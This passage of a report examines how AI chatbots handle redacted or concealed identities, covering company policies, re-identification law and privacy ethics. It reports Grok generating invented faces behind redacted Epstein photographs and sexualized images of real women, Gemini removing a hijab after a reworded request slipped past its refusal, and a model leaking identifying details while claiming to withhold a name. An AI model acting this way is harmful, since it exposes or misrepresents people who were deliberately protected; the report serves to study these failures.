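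In 58% of the attempts that named nobody, the answer still described the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, and it had retrieved the right name in 62% of the interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort retrieved the name in 18% and nearly always returned an empty answer. Both models scored 0%, but Gemini exposed much more. In one case a model wrote that it was withholding the identity for privacy, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named both institutions where the person worked. A reader could probably have found the name with a single search.

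## What rules do AI companies set, and how have their systems behaved?

A privacy instruction protects people only if somebody adds it, so a lot depends on the rules that companies build into their products. Companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the model should act. Both deal mostly with privacy in general, so readers usually have to work out how they apply to a black bar or a blurred face.

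### OpenAI's rules

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was online. This was a root-level rule, so neither users nor companies building on the model could switch it off. What counted as private depended partly on context. In one example, the model gives out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number.

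In another example, which is closer to re-identification, a user wants the home addresses and other details of every employee of a company called Acme. In the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model collects names from professional networking sites, guesses each person's email address, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up homes in public property records. Every step relies on a guess or on something anyone could look up, so the rule seems to cover private facts that a model pieces together. An agent finds the person behind a pseudonym in the same way, though neither the rule nor its examples mention pseudonyms or redaction.

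A separate rule on transforming content is more useful for redacted documents. It let models translate, summarize or reformat sensitive material that a user supplied, because the user already had it, but prohibited them from trying to "create or infer missing parts of the user's disallowed content". OpenAI may have been thinking mainly of incomplete instructions for weapons, but its examples of restricted content include sensitive personal data. Applied to a redacted medical record, the rule would let a model translate the visible text but not guess the blacked-out diagnosis.

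Read literally, the same rule forbids a model from inferring or inventing details but allows it to recover them, even though recovery is the most reliable way to expose someone. When a box is drawn over live text, the covered words are still in the user's own file, so a model could copy them out without adding or inferring anything. The separate privacy rule might still forbid this. OpenAI also told models to assume that users have the right to provide the content they upload, which gives a model little reason to check who drew the box.

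OpenAI has since restructured the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the version of 29 October 2026 is organized around five values, which include minimizing harm and being honest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines, so the October 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to treat private information. He noticed that the explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. He thinks this is a change for the worse because it puts less emphasis on physical harm and on protecting the order in which instructions take priority.

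The new version also tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. That should stop an agent from handing a forbidden search to another agent, but it wouldn't stop a user from dividing the work into harmless-looking parts, as Li did with the scientists' interviews. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A reporter's question about a name in a badly redacted court filing would be a more useful example than most.

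OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit users from compiling or distributing people's private information without their authorization and from building face recognition databases without consent. They also prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This rule could cover an invented face that a user passes off as the real one.

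### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and none of them concerns re-identification. A longer list of values for Claude to weigh includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, as well as values such as the right to access information. Claude might therefore help a historian with a censored letter and decline to help a stalker with a blurred photograph, although no rule mentions either. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy is more specific and prohibits collecting private information, including biometric data such as face recognition, without permission.

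The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and tracking people or making intimate images of them without their consent. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

xAI, which develops Grok, had the shortest rules of the four. Its 2025 acceptable use policy prohibits violating a person's privacy or right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's name and image) and depicting anyone's likeness in a pornographic way. In January 2026, after a public outcry, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

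These rules protect the person in the material and usually depend on whether that person has consented. They apply regardless of who made a redaction or why, so a government that blacks out an embarrassing sentence gets no particular protection, which seems right. But they also do little to help a model recognize that a blurred face is a sign that someone wanted protection.

### Refusing to name faces

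The oldest of these safeguards is refusing to name a person from a photograph. In 2023 OpenAI tested image input for GPT-4 with Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people by describing what a phone's camera sees. That July, *The New York Times* reported that the app had stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind user who had enjoyed its descriptions of people. The app's message was that it had obscured the faces for privacy. Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

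In its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. The card also recorded many requests from blind testers to know what they and the people they met looked like. OpenAI decided to let the testers' app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people as sighted people do.

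The testers' objection is a good one, but it doesn't support naming everyone. Sighted people recognize their friends and some celebrities, but they can't look at a stranger on a train and know her name. A system that named strangers would give blind users, and everyone else, an ability that nobody has by eye. Comparing a face with photographs the user has already labelled is much closer to ordinary recognition. Microsoft's Seeing AI, another app for blind people, has offered this for years. Comparing a face with those of 40 friends would also produce far fewer false matches than comparing it with millions.

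In system prompts it published in August 2024, Anthropic told Claude to respond as if it were completely face blind. Claude could describe a person in a picture and discuss someone the user named, but it could not confirm that the picture showed them. Without that last rule, a user could suggest names one at a time until Claude confirmed one.

OpenAI applied a similar rule to voices in 2024. According to the GPT-4o system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify speakers by voice. The model could still name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", but was supposed to refuse to name a celebrity who said something ordinary. Allowing identification by words but not by voice works for a famous speech, but it offers less protection to people like the scientists and professors in the last section,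 whom agents identified entirely from what they had said.

Since 2023, chatbots have gained the ability to search the web and edit photographs. A rule against naming people doesn't prevent a model from generating a face, and the best-known incidents of 2026 involved AI-generated images.

### The Epstein photographs

At the end of January 2026, the US Justice Department published 3.5 million pages of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. Some X users then asked Grok to show them the faces the department had hidden. DW found one such post with more than 17.6 million views, and explained that the redactions were meant to protect the victims' privacy and spare them further trauma.

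The investigative group Bellingcat searched X for these requests and published its findings on 10 February. Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries* reports that Bellingcat found at least 20 different photographs, many showing children and young women with their faces covered by black boxes but their bodies still visible. One user asked Grok to unblur and identify a child in Epstein's arms. Bellingcat reviewed 31 requests made between 30 January and 5 February, and Grok produced images in response to 27 of them (87%).

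*Incident 1511* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, reports that some of Grok's replies acknowledged that the redactions protected people's privacy. Grok often produced an image anyway. If Grok was following any rule like the older one against naming faces, that rule did not cover generating them.

A black box leaves nothing to recover, so the faces behind the boxes were invented. Bellingcat called some of them "believable" and others "comically bad". The believable ones are probably more dangerous, since people are more likely to mistake them for real children's faces. CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026), which features Bellingcat's research director Giancarlo Fiorella, reports that fake images and false information were spreading as a result.

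The Minneapolis case showed the risk to strangers, but those images can also harm the real victim. Her body and surroundings are still in the picture, and each new version brings it to more people and encourages them to guess who she is. Someone could guess correctly from a room or a date in the file even if the face was wrong.

After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok appeared to block later requests. The timing suggests that the company intervened, but a change in a chatbot's answers can be hard to interpret. When Reuters tested whether Grok would make sexualized pictures of people, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts in a second batch, a lower rate than in the first. Reuters could not tell whether the model had changed, the policy had changed, or the drop was random, and X and xAI didn't answer its questions. With only 43 prompts, the observed 67% rate is compatible with a true rate from about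 53% to 80%.

Bellingcat's figure has a similar margin of error, from about 71% to 95%. That range assumes the 31 requests were a random sample, but they came from a search of public posts. A reply with a startling picture attracts more attention than a refusal and may be easier to find. The search also couldn't include private requests or posts that had already been deleted. The count shows that Grok often did this in public during one week, but not how many people asked, how often Grok refused overall, or what other chatbots would have done with the same photographs.

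### The hijab tests

In autumn 2026 Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman crossing a street. The original showed her in a hijab and a full-length dress. In the version he posted, her hair and arms were bare, and the caption was "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) says it is unclear what software he used, or whether he made the changes himself.

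The post prompted the Guardian journalist Johana Bhuiyan to test four chatbots. She gave them an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. The newspaper published the results on 1 October. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes further tests with a nun's habit, a Sikh man's turban and a woman's dress. The table shows the reported results, and a dash means that none was reported.

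| System | Hijab | Nun's habit | Turban | Dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed | Removed | Removed | Declined |
| Grok | Removed | – | – | Declined, but offered a "less explicit version" |
| Gemini | Declined, then removed after rewording | Removed | Removed after rewording | – |
| Claude | Would decline, but can't edit images | – | – | – |

Gemini first refused to remove a woman's hijab, saying it couldn't alter someone's appearance without their consent. When the Guardian then asked it to make her look more "western", it drew her without the hijab. The second request didn't mention the hijab, so the refusal seems to have depended more on the wording of the request than on the result.

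Nobody had redacted this picture, and the woman's face was visible. A hijab can still count as concealment, because a woman who wears one has usually decided who may see her hair. In a real photograph, she would have concealed herself. A model has to invent the hair, but it can still show her convincingly in a way she chose not to appear.

The body a model draws under a dress is also invented, yet ChatGPT and Grok refused to draw it, so in effect they treated an invented picture as a possible violation. ChatGPT distinguished the two edits by saying that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Grok called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". SmarterArticles concludes that the systems refuse edits that would expose skin. Later in the conversation, ChatGPT acknowledged that exposing the hair of someone who wears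 a hijab can be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

A chatbot's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its answer, but the pattern of edits does fit the SmarterArticles explanation. Even the chatbots' limit on exposing skin was not very firm. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the chatbots refused only "some" requests to remove dresses, and Grok's "less explicit version" could have meant underwear.

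A rule against removing any head covering from a photo would be too broad. People edit hats out of their own holiday pictures, and a woman who wears a hijab might want to see how a new haircut would look on her. An AI system can't tell from the request alone whether the user is the woman in the photo, a friend she has asked for help, or a politician who wants to make a point about her.

The tests were also very small. A chatbot that removed dresses half the time could easily refuse a single request, so one refusal is poor evidence of a reliable safeguard. One compliance does prove that the system can make the edit, though not how often it will. Because the woman didn't exist, the tests also couldn't show how the systems treat a photograph of a real person whom they might recognize or find online.

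### Comparing the rules with the behaviour

The gap between policy and behavior is widest at xAI. Its policy prohibited pornographic likenesses and violations of privacy, but in late December 2025 X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women, based on estimates by *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The policy was clearly not controlling what Grok produced. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one, so better safeguards were available.

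RSN's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* also describes people replying to well-known hijab-wearing creators on X by having Grok remove their head coverings and change their clothes. One user's image drew more than 700,000 views. According to a post quoted in GRB's *xA deepfakes* (2026), Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website Muslim Girl, was suing xAI in November 2026 over sexual deepfakes that removed her hijab. These cases involve real women, so they are better evidence of harm than the Guardian's test picture.

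The Epstein images are harder to judge by xAI's rules. An invented face harms the child in the photograph and anyone who resembles the drawing, but it reveals nothing true about the child, so Grok arguably didn't violate her privacy. A rule against presenting an invented face as a real person's would fit the case better than a rule about private information.

ChatGPT's problem lies more in its rules. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec drew "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes, and ChatGPT's refusal to remove the dress is consistent with it. But the rules described above don't clearly forbid removing a hijab from a picture of a woman who doesn't exist. For a real woman, the rule on likenesses would apply only if the edited picture could mislead people, which depends on what the user does with it. ChatGPT and Gemini also unmasked the senators in Cooper and Farid's test, and neither showed any sign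 of treating a worn mask as something to protect.

Google's written policy and Gemini's first reply both refer to consent. Asking for a more "western" look didn't make the woman any more likely to have consented, so the reason Gemini gave should have ruled out the second edit too.

Claude's reply in the hijab test was consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on judgement, but Claude could not have made the edit anyway. The evidence for text is more direct, because Claude Haiku did try to recover hidden personal details when Jathanna told it to. Those details were fictional and the instructions were explicit, so this was not much of a test of its judgement either. But it does mean that a promise not to unveil a woman in a photograph is little evidence of how Claude would treat a redacted document.

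## What do law and professional ethics ask of someone who can see past a redaction?

Few laws deal with looking behind redactions in general. Some forbid re-identifying people in particular kinds of data, and others govern how lawyers handle an opponent's mistake or how judges treat an enhanced video. So one reader may have to leave a black bar alone while another is free to publish what is under it.

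### Laws against re-identification

Three laws forbid re-identification itself: section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, Article 45 of Japan's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), and a section California added to its *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* in 2020.

| | United Kingdom | Japan | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone | Businesses that use searchable collections of anonymized data | Any "business or other person" |
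| Data covered | De-identified personal data of any kind | Data anonymized to an official standard | De-identified patient data |
| Forbidden act | Re-identifying data without the controller's consent | Seeking deleted identifiers, or matching the data with other information | Re-identifying data or trying to |
| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | Aiming to identify someone | Not specified |
| Research | Defences for academic work and for testing | No general exemption | Exempt under federal ethics rules or a testing contract |

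The "controller" in the British offence is the person or organization responsible for de-identifying the data, such as a hospital that removed the names from its records. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. Someone who gives an AI agent anonymized records and asks it to find out everything it can about patient 12 might be reckless even if they never asked for a name.

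The British offence also requires that the steps a person takes leave the data no longer de-identified. If an AI system invents a name or a face, the data stay as anonymous as they were. Strangers harmed by an invented face, as in the Minneapolis case, would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

A person accused under section 171 must prove any defence they rely on. They can show that the re-identification was necessary to prevent or investigate crime, required by law or a court, or justified in the public interest. They can also show that they reasonably believed the data were about themselves, or that the person the data described had consented or would have consented. Journalists, academics, artists and writers have a defence if they were working towards publication and reasonably believed that the re-identification was in the public interest.

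Section 172 of the same Act gives a separate defence to people who test whether a dataset is safe. They must not have intended to cause damage or distress, must have reasonably believed that the test was in the public interest, and must have notified the regulator or the controller without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. A British researcher who repeated Li's work on the scientists' interviews could probably use this defence, but not if they waited months for a paper to come out before notifying either one.

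Japan's rule is narrower. It covers only data in a collection organized for searching and used for business, so a single redacted letter falls outside it. News organizations are exempt when they handle the data for reporting, and so are professional writers, religious bodies and political organizations when they use it for their own work. Universities have no blanket exemption, although the regulator must not interfere with academic freedom. Different rules, written for public bodies, apply to national universities and some hospitals.

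If a Japanese business breaks Article 45, the regulator can recommend that it stop and, if serious harm is imminent, order it to. Only defying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen for an individual, and a fine of up to 100 million yen for a company. In July 2026 Japan passed amendments that will let the regulator impose financial penalties directly. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) lists the violations that can trigger these penalties, which mostly involve acquiring, using or sharing personal information improperly. Re-identification isn't on that list, so the regulator will probably still have to issue an order first.

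California's ban on re-identification applies to anyone, but only to data that, according to the National Law Review, comes from patient information originally held by a regulated body and meets the de-identification standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Research is exempt if it follows the Common Rule, the federal policy for protecting human subjects. Testing is also exempt if the lawful holder of the data hired the tester under a contract that bans any other use of the results and requires their return or destruction. A security researcher who tests a hospital dataset uninvited and promptly reports the flaw could have a defence in the UK but would break the law in California.

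### When coded data count as personal in the EU

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, has no separate offence of re-identification. It regulates "personal data", meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so it covers data with the names replaced by codes only if the people are still identifiable. To decide whether they are, the GDPR's preamble says to consider every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available.

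The Court of Justice applied this idea to pseudonymized data in September 2025. The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It pseudonymized some of the comments and passed them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

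As the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of *EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the court decided three points:

- A personal opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, so a comment relates to its author whatever its subject.
- Pseudonymized data aren't personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
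- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte couldn't have identified anyone.

The case concerned the regulation that governs EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. The same file can therefore be personal data in one office and not in another.

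This makes the legal status of a text depend partly on what AI can do. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the court held that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. A search agent can name people like the Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' test for a few dollars each, which a company could hardly call disproportionate. Comments that were anonymous for their recipient in 2020 may therefore be personal data now.

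Anyone who names the author of a comment is handling personal data and needs a legal basis, such as consent. The GDPR exempts purely private activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a man who wonders who wrote a review and tells nobody. If he posts the name online, the GDPR normally applies.

The EU may still change the definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under one amendment, data wouldn't necessarily be personal for an organization just because somebody could use them to identify a person. The member states rejected that change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), and so did the EU's data protection authorities, who feared it would significantly narrow what counts as personal data. The member states announced their position in October 2026, in the Council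 of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and it keeps the existing definition.

It also adds a provision on pseudonymization, which *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as clarifying when someone is identifiable. According to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), a draft from early September would have stated that pseudonymized data aren't personal for an organization that can't identify the individual. That would largely write the SRB ruling into the GDPR. None of this was law in late October, and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position.

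### What lawyers must do with a mistake

Suppose a company in a lawsuit sends the opposing lawyer a PDF with a black box over a paragraph of legal advice. The lawyer searches the file for a name and finds it in the text under the box. The lawyer hasn't hacked anything, and the paragraph might win the case.

Under Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, a lawyer who receives a document relating to a client's case must promptly notify the sender if the lawyer knows or reasonably should know that it was sent by mistake. The official comment extends this to data embedded in a file and to material accidentally included with what the sender meant to send. Words under a black box fit that description well. The box is good evidence that the sender meant to withhold them, so the lawyer could hardly claim not to have realized that they were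 sent by mistake.

The rule requires only the notice. Other law determines whether the lawyer must also stop reading or return the document. Bar associations have also disagreed about whether lawyers may look for hidden data. New York's state bar concluded in 2001 that lawyers may not secretly search an opponent's files for it, but the American Bar Association found no general ban in 2006.

In US federal courts, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies once a company claims that a redacted paragraph that the other side can read is privileged (confidential between lawyer and client) or was prepared for trial. The other side must then promptly return, set aside or destroy every copy, and must not use its contents until the claim is resolved. If it has already passed the paragraph on, it must take reasonable steps to get it back. It can also give the paragraph to the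 judge under seal and contest the claim.

The lawyer doesn't have to accept the company's word for what the redaction box protects, but has to let a judge decide. If the box covered an embarrassing sales figure instead of legal advice, this rule wouldn't help the company, though a confidentiality order in the case might.

The company can also lose its protection through carelessness. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an accidental disclosure in a federal case doesn't waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A firm that drew boxes over text without removing it might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, because failures of this kind have been well publicized for years.

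### What journalists may publish

A reporter who finds the same paragraph in a public court file has no duty to notify anyone. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a response to prosecutors who had accused him of lying to them. The lawyers had blacked out parts of it, but reporters could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. That text included an allegation that Manafort had shared polling data from the 2016 campaign with Konstantin Kilimnik, an associate whom the FBI had linked to Russian intelligence. News organizations published the allegation the same day.

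The case for publishing was strong because the allegation concerned a presidential campaign's contacts with a foreign power and the reporters could read the lawyers' exact words.

*The New York Times* found nearly 40 nude pictures in the Justice Department's January 2026 release of Epstein files. They showed young women, possibly including teenagers, whose faces the department had failed to cover. The newspaper told the department, which took most of the pictures down, and reported the failure without showing them. The public needed to know that the department had exposed these women, but not who they were.

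US law might well have allowed the newspaper to name them if it had found their names in the files. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department had mistakenly left a rape victim's full name in a report in its press room. A trainee reporter copied it, and the newspaper printed it against its own policy. A jury awarded the woman $100,000, but the US Supreme Court overturned the award because the paper had published truthful information about a matter of public importance that it had lawfully obtained from the government. The court did not hold that such publication is always protected. The Society of Professional Journalists, whose code many US newsrooms follow, warns its members that legal access to information doesn't make it ethical to publish.

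### A law that requires disclosure and permits redaction

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law in November 2025, gave the US attorney general 30 days to publish the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein in a searchable form. It prohibits redacting anything because of "embarrassment, reputational harm, or political sensitivity", even to protect a senior official or a foreign dignitary. The ban in Executive Order 13526 is narrower and applies only to classifying information.

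The Act also lets the attorney general withhold certain material, including information that would identify victims, images of child sexual abuse, and details that would endanger an active investigation. Redactions for an investigation must be narrow and temporary. The department has to publish a written justification for every redaction.

The Act permits the department to hide victims' identities, but the obligation to do so comes from elsewhere. For example, when a federal judge allowed the release of records from the prosecution of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, he required a senior prosecutor to certify under oath that the department had checked the records to protect victims.

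A court may therefore have required a redaction in these files, or Congress may have prohibited it, depending on whose name it covers. The department redacted too little in some files and too much in others. In early February 2026 it withdrew several thousand documents and other files that might have identified victims. Days later, the Act's two main sponsors in the House of Representatives, Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie, read unredacted files and complained that the department had wrongly hidden the names of six men. The department uncovered the names, and Khanna read them out in the House.

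Four of the six turned out to have no known connection to Epstein and were in the file because their pictures had been in a police photo lineup. Khanna had better access than almost anyone, a good legal argument for disclosure and the correct names, but he had misunderstood why the names were there. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, but it would not have protected a blogger who made the same accusation.

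### AI-enhanced images in court

Courts are concerned instead with whether an image is good enough evidence to put before a jury. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with AI software from Topaz Labs.

An expert for the prosecution compared the two versions and found that the enhanced one had about 16 times as many pixels, so roughly 15 of every 16 had no counterpart in the original. Washington courts use the Frye test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a technique. The judge found that forensic video analysts didn't accept this one and that nobody could inspect how the software had generated the added pixels. He excluded the enhanced version, partly because he expected it to confuse the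 jury and muddle the eyewitness testimony. Both sides could still use the original video.

The ruling fits the mathematics of image restoration well, but it comes from one trial court and doesn't bind others. It also concerned what a jury may see. Police don't need a judge to approve the software before they use an enhanced still to look for a suspect, although a wrong lead can do serious harm long before a trial, as Robert Williams's arrest showed.

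In August 2025 a committee of the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness, the judge would have to test it by the standards for expert testimony, including whether the method is reliable and was reliably applied. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments and can't take effect before December 2027. It probably wouldn't have changed much in *Puloka*, where the defence called a witness to support the enhancement. It is aimed more at a lawyer who plays an enhanced video and lets the jury assume that a camera recorded all of it.

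Louisiana acted sooner, and since August 2025 has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. That puts the duty on the person who brings the picture to court, who is usually best placed to know what happened to it.

### Whose permission counts

These rules differ most over who can lift the concealment. In Britain, re-identifying data is an offence only if the controller hasn't consented, and the consent of the person in the data is a defence. California's list of exceptions doesn't mention the patient's consent, so read literally, it would stop a woman from searching a de-identified dataset for her own record. That seems hard to justify as a protection of her privacy. Legal privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer's faulty redaction doesn't settle whether it still applies. Congress didn't let the department that held the Epstein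 files choose whether to conceal embarrassing material about his associates.

The appearance of a redaction rarely affects what law and professional ethics require. A solid bar, a code number and a box over live text can all get the same protection if they hide the same patient from the same reader. The mark can still be evidence of what someone intended, as it is for an opposing lawyer who finds text under a box.

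Several of the rules also require people to report the failures they find. The British tester must notify the controller or the regulator, and the American lawyer must notify the sender. *The New York Times* told the Justice Department, though no law required it to. In each case, the person who found the failure was best placed to get it fixed, and saying nothing would have left people whose identities were meant to be hidden exposed to the next reader.

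## Should a model treat concealment as a wish it must respect?

Many of the rules in the last section depend on whether someone, such as the hospital that removed the names or the judge who sealed a paragraph, has given permission. A chatbot usually can't tell, because it has only a file and a request. Its developers therefore have to decide how much weight the chatbot should give the concealment itself.

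### Four possible answers

The strictest answer is that concealment is a veto that only the concealer or the concealed person can lift. A woman who has blurred her face may be hiding from a violent ex-husband, and she can't explain this to a stranger's chatbot without giving away what she is trying to hide. A veto means she doesn't have to explain, and it gives a persistent requester nothing to argue with.

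This veto view is close to theories that define privacy as control. In his lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov quotes Charles Fried, who called privacy "the control we have over information about ourselves", and Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1890 that individuals can "ordinarily" decide how much others learn of their thoughts and feelings. "Ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and it is hard to find anyone who defends a veto without them. Gemini came close when it initially refused to remove the hijab on the grounds that it couldn't alter someone's appearance without their consent.

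A more flexible answer treats concealment as evidence of a wish, which a model should weigh against other considerations. Rumbold and Wilson (2018) defend a view of this kind in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had held that people waive their right to keep a picture private if they carelessly leave it where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, so someone who receives a salacious email by mistake isn't thereby entitled to read or forward it.

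They apply the same reasoning to inference. In their example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA data online to support medical research, without realizing that an expert could deduce from it that she has a rare disorder. They argue that a geneticist wrongs her by working this out and telling the newspapers, even though she published the data herself.

This duty applies only when someone has reason to think that the information was once private and that the person it concerns would have wanted to keep it private. A blur or a pseudonym would often be such a reason. Other moral considerations can override the duty, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

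On the harm view, only the expected harm of disclosure matters. A model should therefore refuse to name a woman if doing so would put her in danger, whether or not anyone blurred her face, but if naming her would hurt nobody, the blur is no reason to refuse. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu offer some support for this view in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*. They argue that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, not an action, so nobody can have a right against it. People can have rights only against certain ways of getting information and certain uses of it. This position differs slightly from the harm view, since it could rule out breaking into a safe even if nobody came to harm, but it does make the owner's wish for secrecy much less important.

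The access view is that information should be available by default, and that a model shouldn't guard other people's secrets. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends a principle that would support much of this view. He argues that you can infer anything you like from legitimately obtained information without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, not realizing that this reveals kidney failure. Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and about kidneys from a textbook. He did nothing wrong in learning either, so Mainz doesn't see how combining them could be wrong.

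He also thinks Rumbold and Wilson's view has absurd consequences. If Tim knows that a neighbour's choice of pickup truck would reveal his politics, and that the neighbour wants to keep them private, Tim might have to put his fingers in his ears whenever the neighbour talks about his truck.

Mainz's principle shows at most that drawing an inference is permissible, not that a model should draw one for anybody who asks or that the requester may publish the result. To support those further claims, the access view needs an argument about roles. A doctor or a government department has taken on a duty to keep certain secrets, while a chatbot is supposed to help its user. If a chatbot treats every redaction as a secret it must protect, it will obstruct historians, reporters and blind users who have done nothing wrong.

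### Contextual integrity and a blurred bystander

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which information is shared. A patient expects her doctor to know about her illness, for example, but doesn't expect the doctor to tell her employer. Privacy in this sense doesn't require secrecy, and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects any presumption against sharing. A flow of information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its setting.

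She describes each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and terms of transmission, which are the conditions under which the information moves. The subject's consent is one possible condition. Others include confidentiality, a legal requirement, and a judge's warrant.

Suppose a café posts a photo of its terrace and blurs a customer in the background. A man asks a chatbot who she is, and it identifies her by combining the visible parts of the photo with her friends' public posts.

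| | On the terrace | After the chatbot names her |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The customer, by sitting there | The chatbot, using the café's photograph |
| Recipient | People at nearby tables | The man, and anyone he tells |
| Type of information | Her appearance | Her name and where she was |
| Terms of transmission | She can see who is looking | She doesn't know that anyone is looking |

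Only the subject has stayed the same. Nissenbaum would reject the defense that the customer was in public, where anyone could see her. She points out that people filmed by a video camera can't see who is watching them, as they usually can when someone glances at them. She also argues that ten people each seeing the contents of your shopping cart once is different from one party recording what all ten saw.

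It wouldn't help the man that the chatbot only inferred the name. Nissenbaum considers a norm under which Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. She argues that Facebook's ability to infer it from other data doesn't remove the restriction. Her view directly contradicts Mainz's principle and seems more convincing for a system that can make such inferences about almost anyone. In Mainz's examples, one person draws a conclusion about someone who has spoken to him directly.

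Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but breaking one can be justified by the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Suppose the customer witnessed a stabbing and the accused man's lawyer needs to find her. His interest in a fair trial justifies identifying her to the court but not to everyone who has seen the café's photograph, because the court can summon her without publishing her name.

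The purpose of a setting can also justify protecting people more than their own interests would. Nissenbaum observes that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which puts other people's health at risk too. Similarly, if models will, on request, name members of an online forum for people with addictions, some people who need the forum will never post.

Under the evidence view, the café's blur matters because it shows what somebody wanted. Under contextual integrity, the blur is closer to a condition the café set when it shared the picture, namely that her face stay hidden. The norms that govern such sharing also largely protect a man at the next table whom the café forgot to blur.

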